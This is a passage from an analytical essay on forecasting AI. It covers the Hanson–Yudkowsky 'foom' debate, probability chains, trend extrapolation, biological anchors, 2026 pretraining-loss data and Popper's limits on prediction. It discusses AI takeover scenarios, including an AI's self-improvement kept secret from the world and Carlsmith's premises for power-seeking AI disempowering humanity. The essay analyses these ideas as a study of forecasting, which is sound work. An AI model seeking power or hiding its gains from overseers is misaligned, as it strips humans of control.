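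Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that hundreds of researchers had spent decades testing the concepts of growth theory, while Yudkowsky's concepts were new and he had come up with them himself. Yudkowsky then read Hanson's paper modelling an economy with machine workers, which covered cheaper and more numerous minds but not faster ones. He asked how many new assumptions someone could add to a tested model before it became untested. Hanson answered that economists normally begin with a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with how fast each one thinks. Yudkowsky thought this hid the important difference between more workers and faster ones, since nine women cannot have a baby in one month. Hanson later agreed that a model could treat the speed of researchers separately, but he never gave a clear rule for how far one can extend a tested idea.

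### Explosive models and the missing orders of magnitude

Yudkowsky also had a mathematical reason to expect abrupt change. If a bondholder spends the interest each year, total receipts grow linearly, but if they reinvest it, receipts grow exponentially. Human technology already grows roughly exponentially with unchanged human brains, so Yudkowsky thought that using technology to improve the brains themselves would either speed up growth further or soon stop producing gains. In his view, a steady pace that people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He compared this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies down if each neutron leads to an average of 0.9994 new ones and grows exponentially if it leads to 1.0006.

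Hanson answers in "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans" by imagining a company that has studied many models of demand for its product. In nearly all of them, demand grows either far too slowly or explosively, so the company tells investors that even a 0.1% chance of the explosive case makes it a bargain. Hanson argues that investors should be unimpressed, because very few million-dollar investments return billions. Yudkowsky pointed out that Microsoft and Google exist. Hanson replied that things do sometimes explode, but that finding models in which they do is not much evidence that they will.

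Hanson is right that the share of imaginable models that produce an intelligence explosion is not the probability of one. Yudkowsky's argument needs evidence about how strong the feedback is compared with everything that slows it down, and in 2008 he offered mostly indirect evidence from biology. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, so he inferred that evolution had not run into steeply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. Hanson thought the ratio was far from enough to show this.

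Hanson was losing patience by the time of "What Core Argument?" on 10 December. He estimated that foom would require an AI's total capacity to get things done, something like its economic output, to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in roughly a week. The world has on the order of ten billion people, so an AI able to overpower them all would need roughly ten orders of magnitude more capacity than one person, and it would start out far below one person.

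Yudkowsky replied that an improvement of twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right, unless Hanson meant the very end of the process, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected people to spend some number of years pushing an AI up to a critical point. From there it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude (about 7 to 20 doublings) before it had nanotechnology, and would keep improving afterwards. The next day he added that the main argument would survive even if foom took two years.

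The correction makes Yudkowsky's position more plausible, and it fits his view that the destination is easier to predict than the timing. But timing changes the consequences. Hanson observed that if people noticed the AI after the first of the two years, they might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that a project could keep a secret for two years. By then they had moved from the physics of minds to the behaviour of governments and the security of laboratories, which Yudkowsky's causal argument barely covered.

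They also disagreed about what human failings imply. Yudkowsky thought that correcting obvious flaws, such as the time scientists spend on red herrings, could speed up the mental part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. When they debated at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, the main effect was to make the audience less sure, as 85 people took a side before the debate and only 65 did afterwards.

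### Reference class tennis

The dispute continued on LessWrong in January 2010, when a user posted an essay called "Reference class of the unclassreferenceable". It put the singularity in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, all of which had so far been wrong. Yudkowsky replied in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He used "conversation halter" to mean an argument meant to cut off further debate, and he thought people should not use one unless their knowledge justified stopping, for example because repeated experiments had settled the exact point at issue.

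The essay shows why he was worried. Someone who compares the singularity with religious prophecies gets a base rate of zero. Comparing it with farming and industry gives a low rate, and comparing it with technologies that physics allows and rich companies badly want gives a much higher one. The rate depends almost entirely on the choice of class, and defending that choice means arguing about causes. Hanson denied that he was trying to end the conversation. He wanted people to discuss how reliable each abstraction had been. He suggested collecting past topics, recording what each style of reasoning had implied about them, and checking who turned out to be right, which would have been the best way to settle the matter.

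In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted a critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong. He argued, among other things, that its staff neglected the difference between an agent, which acts on its own, and a tool such as Google Maps, which works out a route for the user to drive. Yudkowsky published a reply in June, and in the comments he complained about what he called "reference class tennis". He wrote that everyone has a favourite comparison, with Hanson using the farming and industrial revolutions and the inventor Ray Kurzweil using everything that follows Moore's law. He preferred his conversations with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which they would imagine a particular AI design and try to work out what it would do.

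The argument over tools is a fair test of that preference. The familiar case of the route planner suggested that people could keep advanced AI in an advisory role. Anyone who thought about incentives would have noticed that customers often want the job done, not just advice on how to do it, and developers have since put great effort into AI agents. Karnofsky had changed his mind about much of the critique by 2016, when Open Philanthropy began to fund the institute.

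In "Foom Debate, Again" (2013), Hanson denied that he had one true analogy and used the past transitions as a weak starting point. Over the last few million years, he wrote, dozens of factors that affect growth had come and gone, but overall growth had made only three sudden, sustained jumps. He argued that an AI's ability to change its own design would be another such factor, and that most new factors do not cause a jump.

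This is a better argument than an analogy alone, and it can be combined with Yudkowsky's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three factors in sixty caused a jump. The base rate is then 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If the causal arguments for foom are five times as likely to look this good when a factor will cause a jump as when it won't, the odds become 5 to 19, a probability of about 21%. Hanson and Yudkowsky could agree on this procedure and still disagree about the number five. Hanson would want to know how often equally good arguments had failed, which nobody had counted.

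Yudkowsky later came to think that many people had learned to distrust theories too much. He described a company founder who assumed that his firm would grow no larger than the average firm in a related industry, though its product had a different use and few direct competitors. The founder thought it immodest to work out who might need the product. Yudkowsky advised building a theory, using it to predict what will happen, and dropping it if the prediction fails. This is sensible for a founder, who will soon see whether customers buy, but it helps much less with a thirty-year forecast unless the theory also predicts something that people can check within a few years.

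### Long chains of argument

Karnofsky also objected in 2012 that the institute's scenario was far more specific than it looked and needed many separate claims to be true. This is a serious objection because the probabilities multiply. If an argument has ten independent steps, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 35%. At 80% per step, it is about 11%.

But steps are often not independent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the basic theory behind an argument is right, in which case all ten steps hold. If the theory is wrong, each step still has an even chance of holding by luck. Each step then has a 90% chance of holding (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), just as before. But the chance that all ten hold is now slightly over 80%, because they all depend on the same theory.

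There may also be several ways to reach the same outcome. In "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.", Yudkowsky gave three reasons to expect a sudden jump in AI: an AI that improves itself could get better at making further improvements, a small change in design could matter as much as the one between chimpanzees and humans, and an AI could suddenly acquire a thousand times as much hardware. Any one might be enough. If three independent routes each have a 35% chance of leading to an outcome, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.65<sup>3</sup>, or 73%.

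Correlation weakens this reply. If all three routes depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and each has a 70% chance of working when it is true, then each route still has a 35% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 49%. Someone who uses correlation to defend a long chain of steps should therefore accept that it also weakens an argument from alternative routes. Yudkowsky's three routes share assumptions, including the one Hanson doubted most, that one AI could keep its gains to itself.

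The same post contains a weaker argument about speed. In a week, a 2-gigahertz processor can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations in a row, and in a century about 10<sup>19</sup>. Yudkowsky considered the range between them a small part of the scale of possible durations, so he thought any foom would probably take less than a week or more than a century. That follows only if every power of ten is about equally likely. But people will build the AI in factories and laboratories that run on human schedules, which is a good reason to expect months or years to be more likely than he allowed.

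Multiplying probabilities can also mislead people who do it carefully. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance of the nomination. He won it, which doesn't prove the estimate wrong. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, and should get much better than even odds at the sixth. Yudkowsky calls the error of ignoring this the multiple-stage fallacy.

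Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, used a chain of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance that AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
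|---|---|---|
| Building AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building versions that don't seek power is much harder than building versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
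| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The arithmetic is correct, and Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, so he did not have to assume that the premises are independent. The later probabilities are hard to estimate. Estimating the fifth, for instance, requires imagining a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and judging how well governments would respond.

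Small changes to the probabilities of several premises can change the final figure a lot. Raising the third and fifth from 40% to 60%, and the fourth from 65% to 80%, increases it from 5% to 14%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10%. The total is not precise, but his table is still more useful than a single number because a critic can say which premise is wrong and by how much. Dividing an argument into more steps does not make its conclusion less likely.

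### AI progress since the debate

Both men have found support in later events. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from the rules alone, and after three days of training it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a good general design matters more than a large store of human knowledge. Hanson answered that a system for one narrow game is weak evidence about systems that must do everything.

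Language models are harder to assign to a side. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and much of their improvement came from more data and computing power. This resembles Hanson's 2011 prediction that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to content and hardware. But a single model can also write software, translate and discuss medicine, which resembles what Yudkowsky expected. He predicted that an AI able to do human-level research in one field could also learn many other jobs, and he doubted that progress would come from a large population of specialists.

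In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" (2008), Yudkowsky also ruled out a course in which programmers take an AI that does little to modify itself and push it to human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then somewhat beyond, with smooth progress throughout. By late 2026 several competing companies had moved a good way along a path that looked like this. They had not reached the end of it, so the prediction has not failed. A causal theory of the distant future needs checkable claims of this kind.

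The most direct evidence concerns whether AI is speeding up its own development. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. In November, The News International covered an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent gains.

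The two statements can both be true. If each advance is harder than the last, AI may be doing much useful work that only keeps progress steady, as the growing research staff did for chips. On Hanson's view, AI then looks like one more helpful factor in an economy that has absorbed many. Someone who reasons like Yudkowsky can answer that the loop hasn't closed while people still have to take part in most of the changes, and that a chain reaction just below its threshold also looks unremarkable. The steady index fits both accounts, but their predictions should begin to differ as the human share of the work falls.

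## The case for extrapolating trends and past growth

A forecaster who can't tell whether Hanson or Yudkowsky has the better theory of AI can still measure how fast something has been changing and extrapolate the trend. For example, they can forecast that solar panels will keep getting cheaper without knowing why. This method is much easier to test than a theory of intelligence, though it looks cruder. Researchers can make thousands of forecasts from past dates, using only the data available then, and measure the errors.

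### How wrong trends usually are

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested trend extrapolation on 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polyester and Japanese beer. At each date they took the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years, continued it for up to 20 years, and compared the forecast with the actual cost. This gave them 6,391 forecasts.

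They describe the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the log of the cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is the average yearly change (negative if costs are falling) and $n_t$ is that year's random shock. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the cost starts falling again from a higher level and doesn't return to the old trend line. Forecast errors therefore grow with the horizon, even for a forecaster who knows $\mu$ exactly.

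In practice forecasters have to estimate $\mu$ from a limited record, which adds a second source of error. If $s$ is the typical size of a yearly shock, $t$ is the horizon in years and $m$ is the number of years of data, then

$$\text{variance of the error} \approx s^2\left(t + \frac{t^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from shocks piling up. The second comes from getting the slope wrong, which does more damage the longer the forecaster follows it. (The full formula also multiplies everything by $(m-1)/(m-3)$, because $s$ is an estimate too. This matters little unless $m$ is small.)

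The paper estimates $s = 0.15$ for solar modules. With 20 years of data, the bracket at one year is 1.05, so one standard error in log cost is 0.15 × √1.05, or 0.154, which is a factor of about 1.2 in cost. At thirty years the bracket is 30 + 45, or 75, and one standard error is 1.30, a factor of about 3.7. Uncertainty in the slope accounts for 5% of the variance at one year and 60% at thirty.

This simple version is too confident because it assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. The data provide strong evidence against that assumption, since a year of unusually slow progress tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond added a correlation between neighbouring years and chose the strength that best matched the errors they had observed. In the solar example, the correlation hardly changes the error one year ahead but makes it much larger thirty years ahead.

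| Horizon | One standard error, independent shocks | One standard error, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.2 |
| 10 years | factor of 1.8 | factor of 2.2 |
| 20 years | factor of 2.6 | factor of 3.6 |
| 30 years | factor of 3.7 | factor of 5.8 |

Whether a factor of 5.8 is tolerable depends on the question. If costs have been falling by about 10% a year, the central forecast for thirty years ahead is a twentieth of today's cost, and the range of one standard error either way runs from less than a hundredth to almost a third. That range is too wide for setting a budget. But the chance that the technology will cost more than it does today is only about 5%, so the forecast still gives the likely direction and rough scale of the change.

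This is a better record than most long-range forecasts have, but it has limits. The tests stopped at 20 years, so the thirty-year figures are an extrapolation. Beyond about eleven years, where data are thinner, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. That is reasonable in a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster looking at a new technology doesn't yet know whether its costs will clearly fall.

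Adding a sensible causal variable to a forecast can improve very little on extrapolating the trend. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles, because producers gain experience and not because time passes. In tests on past data, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than a plain time trend, and that the two usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount. Part of the reason is that production of a successful technology often grows at a steady rate, in which case the two methods give nearly the same forecast. The result therefore doesn't show that causes are useless in forecasting.

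### Models against experts

Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three. One case is weak evidence, but Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made a systematic comparison in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They collected earlier probabilistic forecasts by experts for six energy technologies, produced their own forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law using data from the same period, and checked both against actual costs in 2019.

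The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer to it. Despite being less accurate for 2019, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models for 2030, which counts against relying on expert judgement. Simple algorithms also beat individual forecasters in a 2022 tournament.

However, Meng and colleagues found that every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. They think the likely reason is a structural change across the energy sector, as government policies and market forces pushed clean technologies forward together. If so, this weakens the result in two ways. The six technologies shared a cause of error, so they provide less evidence than six independent cases would. The models also beat the experts partly because they made smaller errors about a change that neither predicted.

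### Hanson's growth modes

Cost curves cover decades, but a singularity would change the growth of the whole economy. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found that three periods of exponential growth described the data well.

| Growth mode | Doubling time of world output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
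|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 224,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 6 years | about 140 times |

Another speed-up of the same size would produce an economy that doubles every nine to sixteen days. Hanson estimates the timing from a second pattern. Each earlier growth mode multiplied world output by a few hundred, or about eight doublings, before the next one took over, and industry has already gone through several doublings. He concluded that this "weakly suggests" a new mode this fast within the next century.

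Hanson's approach is attractive because it extrapolates the breaks in past growth as well as the growth between them, which leaves room for another change as large as the earlier ones. Someone in 1700 who extrapolated only the growth of farming societies would have missed the industrial revolution. The approach also doesn't require a view about how machines think.

But there are only three modes, which give only two speed-ups to extrapolate from. If speed-ups follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, small-sample statistics based on the two in the table give a 90% range for the next one of about 10 times to about 3,500 times. That corresponds to a doubling time from sixteen hours to seven or eight months.

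Even that range depends on the doubling time used for industry. Hanson's fitted curve gives six years, but the world economy has never grown that fast for long. In a June 1998 mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he put the actual doubling time at 15 years and expected a doubling time of between one month and four years in the next growth mode. Replacing six years with 15 in the table lowers the second speed-up from 140 to 60. The two past speed-ups then differ so much that a 90% range calculated the same way includes a large slowdown.

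Exponential growth within each mode is also open to question. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) studied total factor productivity, the part of output that economists can't attribute to more labour or capital. They found that, across countries and periods, it grows by a constant amount rather than a constant percentage. If productivity rises by one unit a year, it grows by 2% when it starts at 50 but only 1% when it reaches 100. Hanson's series covers total output, including the effect of growing populations, so this finding doesn't directly refute his. But it suggests that a curve can look exponential for a long time and still be unsafe to extrapolate.

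### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used trends in computing to forecast when transformative AI might arrive. In her draft report, she estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody would be able to afford that much.

Cotra estimated the amount of computation using comparisons with biology, the "anchors". The smallest was the computation that a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, roughly 10<sup>24</sup> operations before adjustments. The largest was all the computation in the nervous systems of animals over the course of evolution, roughly 10<sup>41</sup>. The estimates in between were for artificial networks about as powerful as a brain, and varied mainly with how long the system must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability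 distribution.

She then projected that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed about every two to three years, and that companies would increase spending on their largest training runs until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. From these trends she calculated the chance, for each year, that companies could afford the required computation, and it passed 50% around 2050.

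A simplified version shows that the forecast date can depend more on the rate of one trend than on a thousandfold change in the size of the task. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Suppose transformative AI needs 10<sup>34</sup> with the methods of 2020, which is 36.5 more doublings. If hardware and algorithms each double in efficiency every two and a half years and spending doubles every two years, the total is 1.3 doublings a year and the date is 2048. Cutting the requirement a thousandfold brings the date forward by less than eight years. But if algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, as researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024, the total becomes 2.4 doublings a year and the date becomes 2035, 13 years earlier.

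Yudkowsky attacked the report in a late 2021 essay that called biology-inspired timelines a trick that never works. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison with the brain in 1988 and estimated a date around 2010. Yudkowsky's main objection was that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is almost no guide to the amount a machine needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he noted, and nobody concludes that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argued that the computation a project needs depends on what its designers know, and he saw no way to predict the discoveries that would change the amount. Karnofsky defended the report as a way to set rough bounds on the date, particularly a soft limit on how late it was likely to be.

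In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040. In a 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander judged that most of her disputed assumptions had held up. He credited her with foreseeing the AI boom and correctly predicting that more computation would keep producing more capable systems, but thought her headline date was about twenty years too late.

"Too late" here means later than people now expect, since nobody has yet built AI that is transformative in Karnofsky's sense. If current expectations are roughly right, Yudkowsky correctly identified the weak point, because knowledge of algorithms advanced much faster than the report assumed. But his essay gave readers nothing to use in place of the report's estimate. Cotra's forecast did much of what one can ask of a first attempt, because people could trace its error to a particular number and correct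 it.

### What an extrapolator should have said in 2025

Extrapolation fails when trends break, and data published in 2026 provide an unusually clear test. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from inside OpenAI. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen, before the later training that turns it into an assistant.

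Cotra had by then moved to METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

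Someone inside OpenAI who extrapolated the trend at the end of 2025 would have been badly wrong within a few months. Applied properly, the method would have given them a central forecast but no way to tell how far to trust it. The record then contained only about three yearly changes, and with $m = 3$ the factor $(m-1)/(m-3)$ in Farmer and Lafond's formula has no finite value.

Outsiders couldn't see the loss figures, but they had other measures, and one had already departed from its earlier trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. Growth sped up in April 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*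 showed a similar speed-up.

One break in four years is weak evidence for a base rate, but using it is better than assuming no breaks. Taken at face value, it implies a 25% chance of another break within a year, 44% within two years and near certainty within thirty. So in 2025 a careful forecaster should have treated a continuation of the recent trend as the most likely outcome for 2026, with perhaps a one-in-four chance of a break, and should not have projected a single trend to 2055. Farmer and Lafond's error bars partly allow for breaks, because their cost data include several broken trends. Forecasters who extend one AI benchmark usually have no similar record of past errors to draw on.

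The 2026 break may also be less dramatic than it looks. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the slow years and the fast months belong on a single line, which falls by roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier slope rather than seven times. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of how OpenAI had measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers this unlikely but can't rule it out. METR has since widened its estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

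A more serious difficulty is that the trends in different measures broke at different times. OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while its models became far more capable. When the loss did start to fall quickly, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's showed a matching break. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains part of this by noting that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss also seems to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly.

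Combining data from different companies can also hide each company's trend. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace of progress on Epoch AI's index once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. The industry's best score followed whichever company was ahead, so someone who reads about both accelerations may conclude that progress is now four times as fast, when each company has only doubled its pace. Nostalgebraist's reading is plausible but not established, because the data for individual companies are sparse.

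A forecaster who chooses the right measure and predicts it correctly still has to work out what it means. When OpenAI published its loss curve, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Measures of task length seem closer to what people care about, since they estimate how long a task an AI can complete with a given reliability, based on the time a skilled person would need. METR's estimate used to double every seven months but has doubled in about half that time on recent models, which is tenfold growth a year according to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*.

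Yet Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated task lengths with what OpenAI and Google had reported about AI use in their own research. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is unsurprising because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. But at a doubling time of seven months, a factor of 33 is about three years of progress, and Naam found that the gap was growing. An extrapolator would also need a trend for how benchmark results translate into useful work, and the data for that trend cover only a few months.

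## The case that the distant future cannot be forecast, and what it means for planning

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that most grand predictions about history came from mistaking trends for laws of nature, so the broken trends in AI would not have surprised him. He also believed he could prove such predictions impossible. If he was right, it hardly matters whether Hanson, Yudkowsky or Cotra has the best method.

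### Popper's argument from future knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper summarised his proof that nobody can predict the course of history. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, he argued, and nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. Masrani quotes the argument in full in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. Popper was arguing against "historicism", his word for the belief that social scientists can find the laws or trends behind history and use them to predict its course. Marxism was a main target.

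The argument depends mainly on its second premise. Anyone who could state next year's discovery today would already have made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes a more general version, in which no predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. Popper applied this to whole societies, and he credited Alan Turing with the technique behind the proof.

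The premise proves less than it seems to. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper made future knowledge unpredictable by definition, because he counted only what people don't yet know. That definition doesn't show that there will be any such knowledge. Similarly, a professor can truthfully tell students that they don't know the answers to the questions they can't answer, even if the exam contains no such questions. The article's author would still bet on plenty of surprises, but on the basis of experience rather than logic.

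People can also predict that a discovery will come without knowing what it will contain. In 1990, the planners of the Human Genome Project expected to read the human genome in about fifteen years. They did not know the sequence, but they had methods that worked and could estimate how much work was left. The project finished in 2003, two years early. Predicting which treatments would follow would have been far harder.

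Popper accepted predictions that something will happen under certain conditions, and he ruled out forecasts only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. His argument still applies to forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, because the date depends heavily on what researchers will learn. Cotra's forecast was weakest on this point, since algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed. But she spread her forecast over many decades, and Popper's proof does not show that such a spread must be useless.

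Popper's other argument is that laws support long-range forecasts only in systems that are isolated and repeat themselves, like the solar system, which is why astronomers can predict eclipses. A trend only describes what has happened so far, and it can stop when the conditions behind it change. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had argued that forecasting dangerous AI is harder than forecasting climate change but not a different kind of problem. Masrani uses Popper's distinction to reply that climate scientists have physical laws to work from, while AI forecasters have only trends.

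That contrast is too sharp. The temperature in 2100 can't be worked out from physics alone, because it also depends on how much fuel people burn, which depends on inventions, prices and politics. So climate scientists publish separate forecasts for several emissions paths, which are conditional predictions of the kind Popper allowed. Farmer and Lafond's work on costs also shows that a trend can be useful without being a law, as long as forecasters measure how far off its predictions tend to be. AI forecasters mostly lack that measurement, so Popper's warning applies more strongly to them.

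The futurist Anders Sandberg challenged Popper's critique in a 2021 talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society. In the abstract, *Popper vs macrohistory*, he promises to show where the critique "overshoots its goal" and in what sense people can study the distant future in a falsifiable way. His own work on physical limits is a good example of such study. In Clearer Thinking's *Physical limits and the long-term future* (2024), he explains the Landauer limit, the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. At room temperature, one watt allows at most about 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures a second, whatever the computer's design. Sandberg notes that a computer that never erases anything could in principle avoid this energy use. Limits like this restrict what any future civilisation can do, but we can infer almost nothing from them about what it will do or when.

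### Small causes

Someone could accept all of these replies to Popper and still think history is too unstable to forecast. Small errors multiply in a chaotic system, and an error that doubles every $d$ days grows by a factor of $2^{t/d}$ over $t$ days. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately adds only about twenty days of useful forecasts, because ten doublings make an error about a thousand times larger.

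How much chaos limits forecasting depends on how fast small errors grow. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic too, but small errors there take about five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7, so people who predict eclipses can ignore them. Nobody knows how fast such errors grow in societies, and the rate presumably varies by question. Tetlock blamed "butterfly dynamics" for the failures of long-range political forecasts, though the philosopher Christian Tarsney notes in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) that accuracy in Tetlock's data fell towards chance without reaching it.

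Accidents can change history. In 1914 a driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped Archduke Franz Ferdinand's car within a few feet of his assassin. Inventions often seem less vulnerable to accidents. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, so an accident to either man would hardly have delayed it. Sensitivity to small causes is therefore a strong reason to distrust forecasts of who will build a technology, when, and under what government, but a much weaker reason to doubt that somebody will build it, unless a war or a ban could stop everyone at once.

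### Vinge's limit

Vinge's argument is different because he put the limit of forecasting at a particular event, the singularity. If a singularity is the point at which people's models of the world stop working, then by definition people can't foresee what comes after it. But it doesn't follow that such a point will ever come. The claim that it will is itself a long-range forecast, and Vinge suggested dates for it. Anyone who doubts all distant forecasts therefore has to doubt this one too.

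The abstract of *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places the idea of the singularity on the border between what Popper called "technological prediction" and what he dismissed as "prophecy". A technological prediction describes what will happen if people build something a certain way, while a prophecy describes what will happen whatever they do. Vinge's singularity has elements of both, since people would have to build the machines but could not understand what followed.

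Even after that point, some things could still be forecast. In an example Yudkowsky has often used, a weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can very confidently predict that the grandmaster will win. The player can do this because he knows the grandmaster is trying to win, so the example helps much less with machines whose goals nobody knows. Vinge's argument is strongest against detailed forecasts of life after the singularity and hardly affects forecasts of the years before it, which matter most to anyone making plans now.

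### From "if" to "then"

Even a reasonable forecast can mislead people who forget how uncertain it was. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, describes this in *If and Then* (2007), an attack on the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement. A writer begins with "if this ever became possible" and, by the end of the sentence, is discussing a problem that demands attention now. In Nordmann's clearest example, if doctors could stop people from ageing, it would be fair to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. He thought enthusiasts slid from there to the claim that people who doubt the research today are accomplices to murder, which doesn't follow.

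He objected that this habit makes remote possibilities look likely and diverts scarce ethical attention from technologies that are already changing people's lives. He also thought that people today have no sensible standpoint from which to judge beings radically unlike themselves. He preferred the way people had handled global warming, where they first convinced themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and Arie Rip again warned against letting the ethics of nanotechnology become "speculative ethics".

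One of Nordmann's examples can now be checked. According to notes from a workshop on devices that connect brains to computers, paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute a few years later. At a similar rate of progress, the devices might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann doubted that any trend led from spelling out letters to speech-like communication of thought. In 2023, two research teams reported patients communicating at 62 and 78 words a minute through brain implants, around half the speed of ordinary conversation. The forecast was too early, but it was much closer than his criticism suggested. He was right to doubt the communication of thought, though, because the implants decoded the patients' attempts to move their mouths, which is a long way from reading thoughts.

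Nordmann's judgement of AI looks worse. He criticised Nick Bostrom for writing that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years, and called the prospect "incredible". Less than twenty years later, that prospect is one of several governments' main concerns. If ethicists had discussed only what seemed credible to Nordmann in 2007, they would have left out AI, which turned out to need the most preparation.

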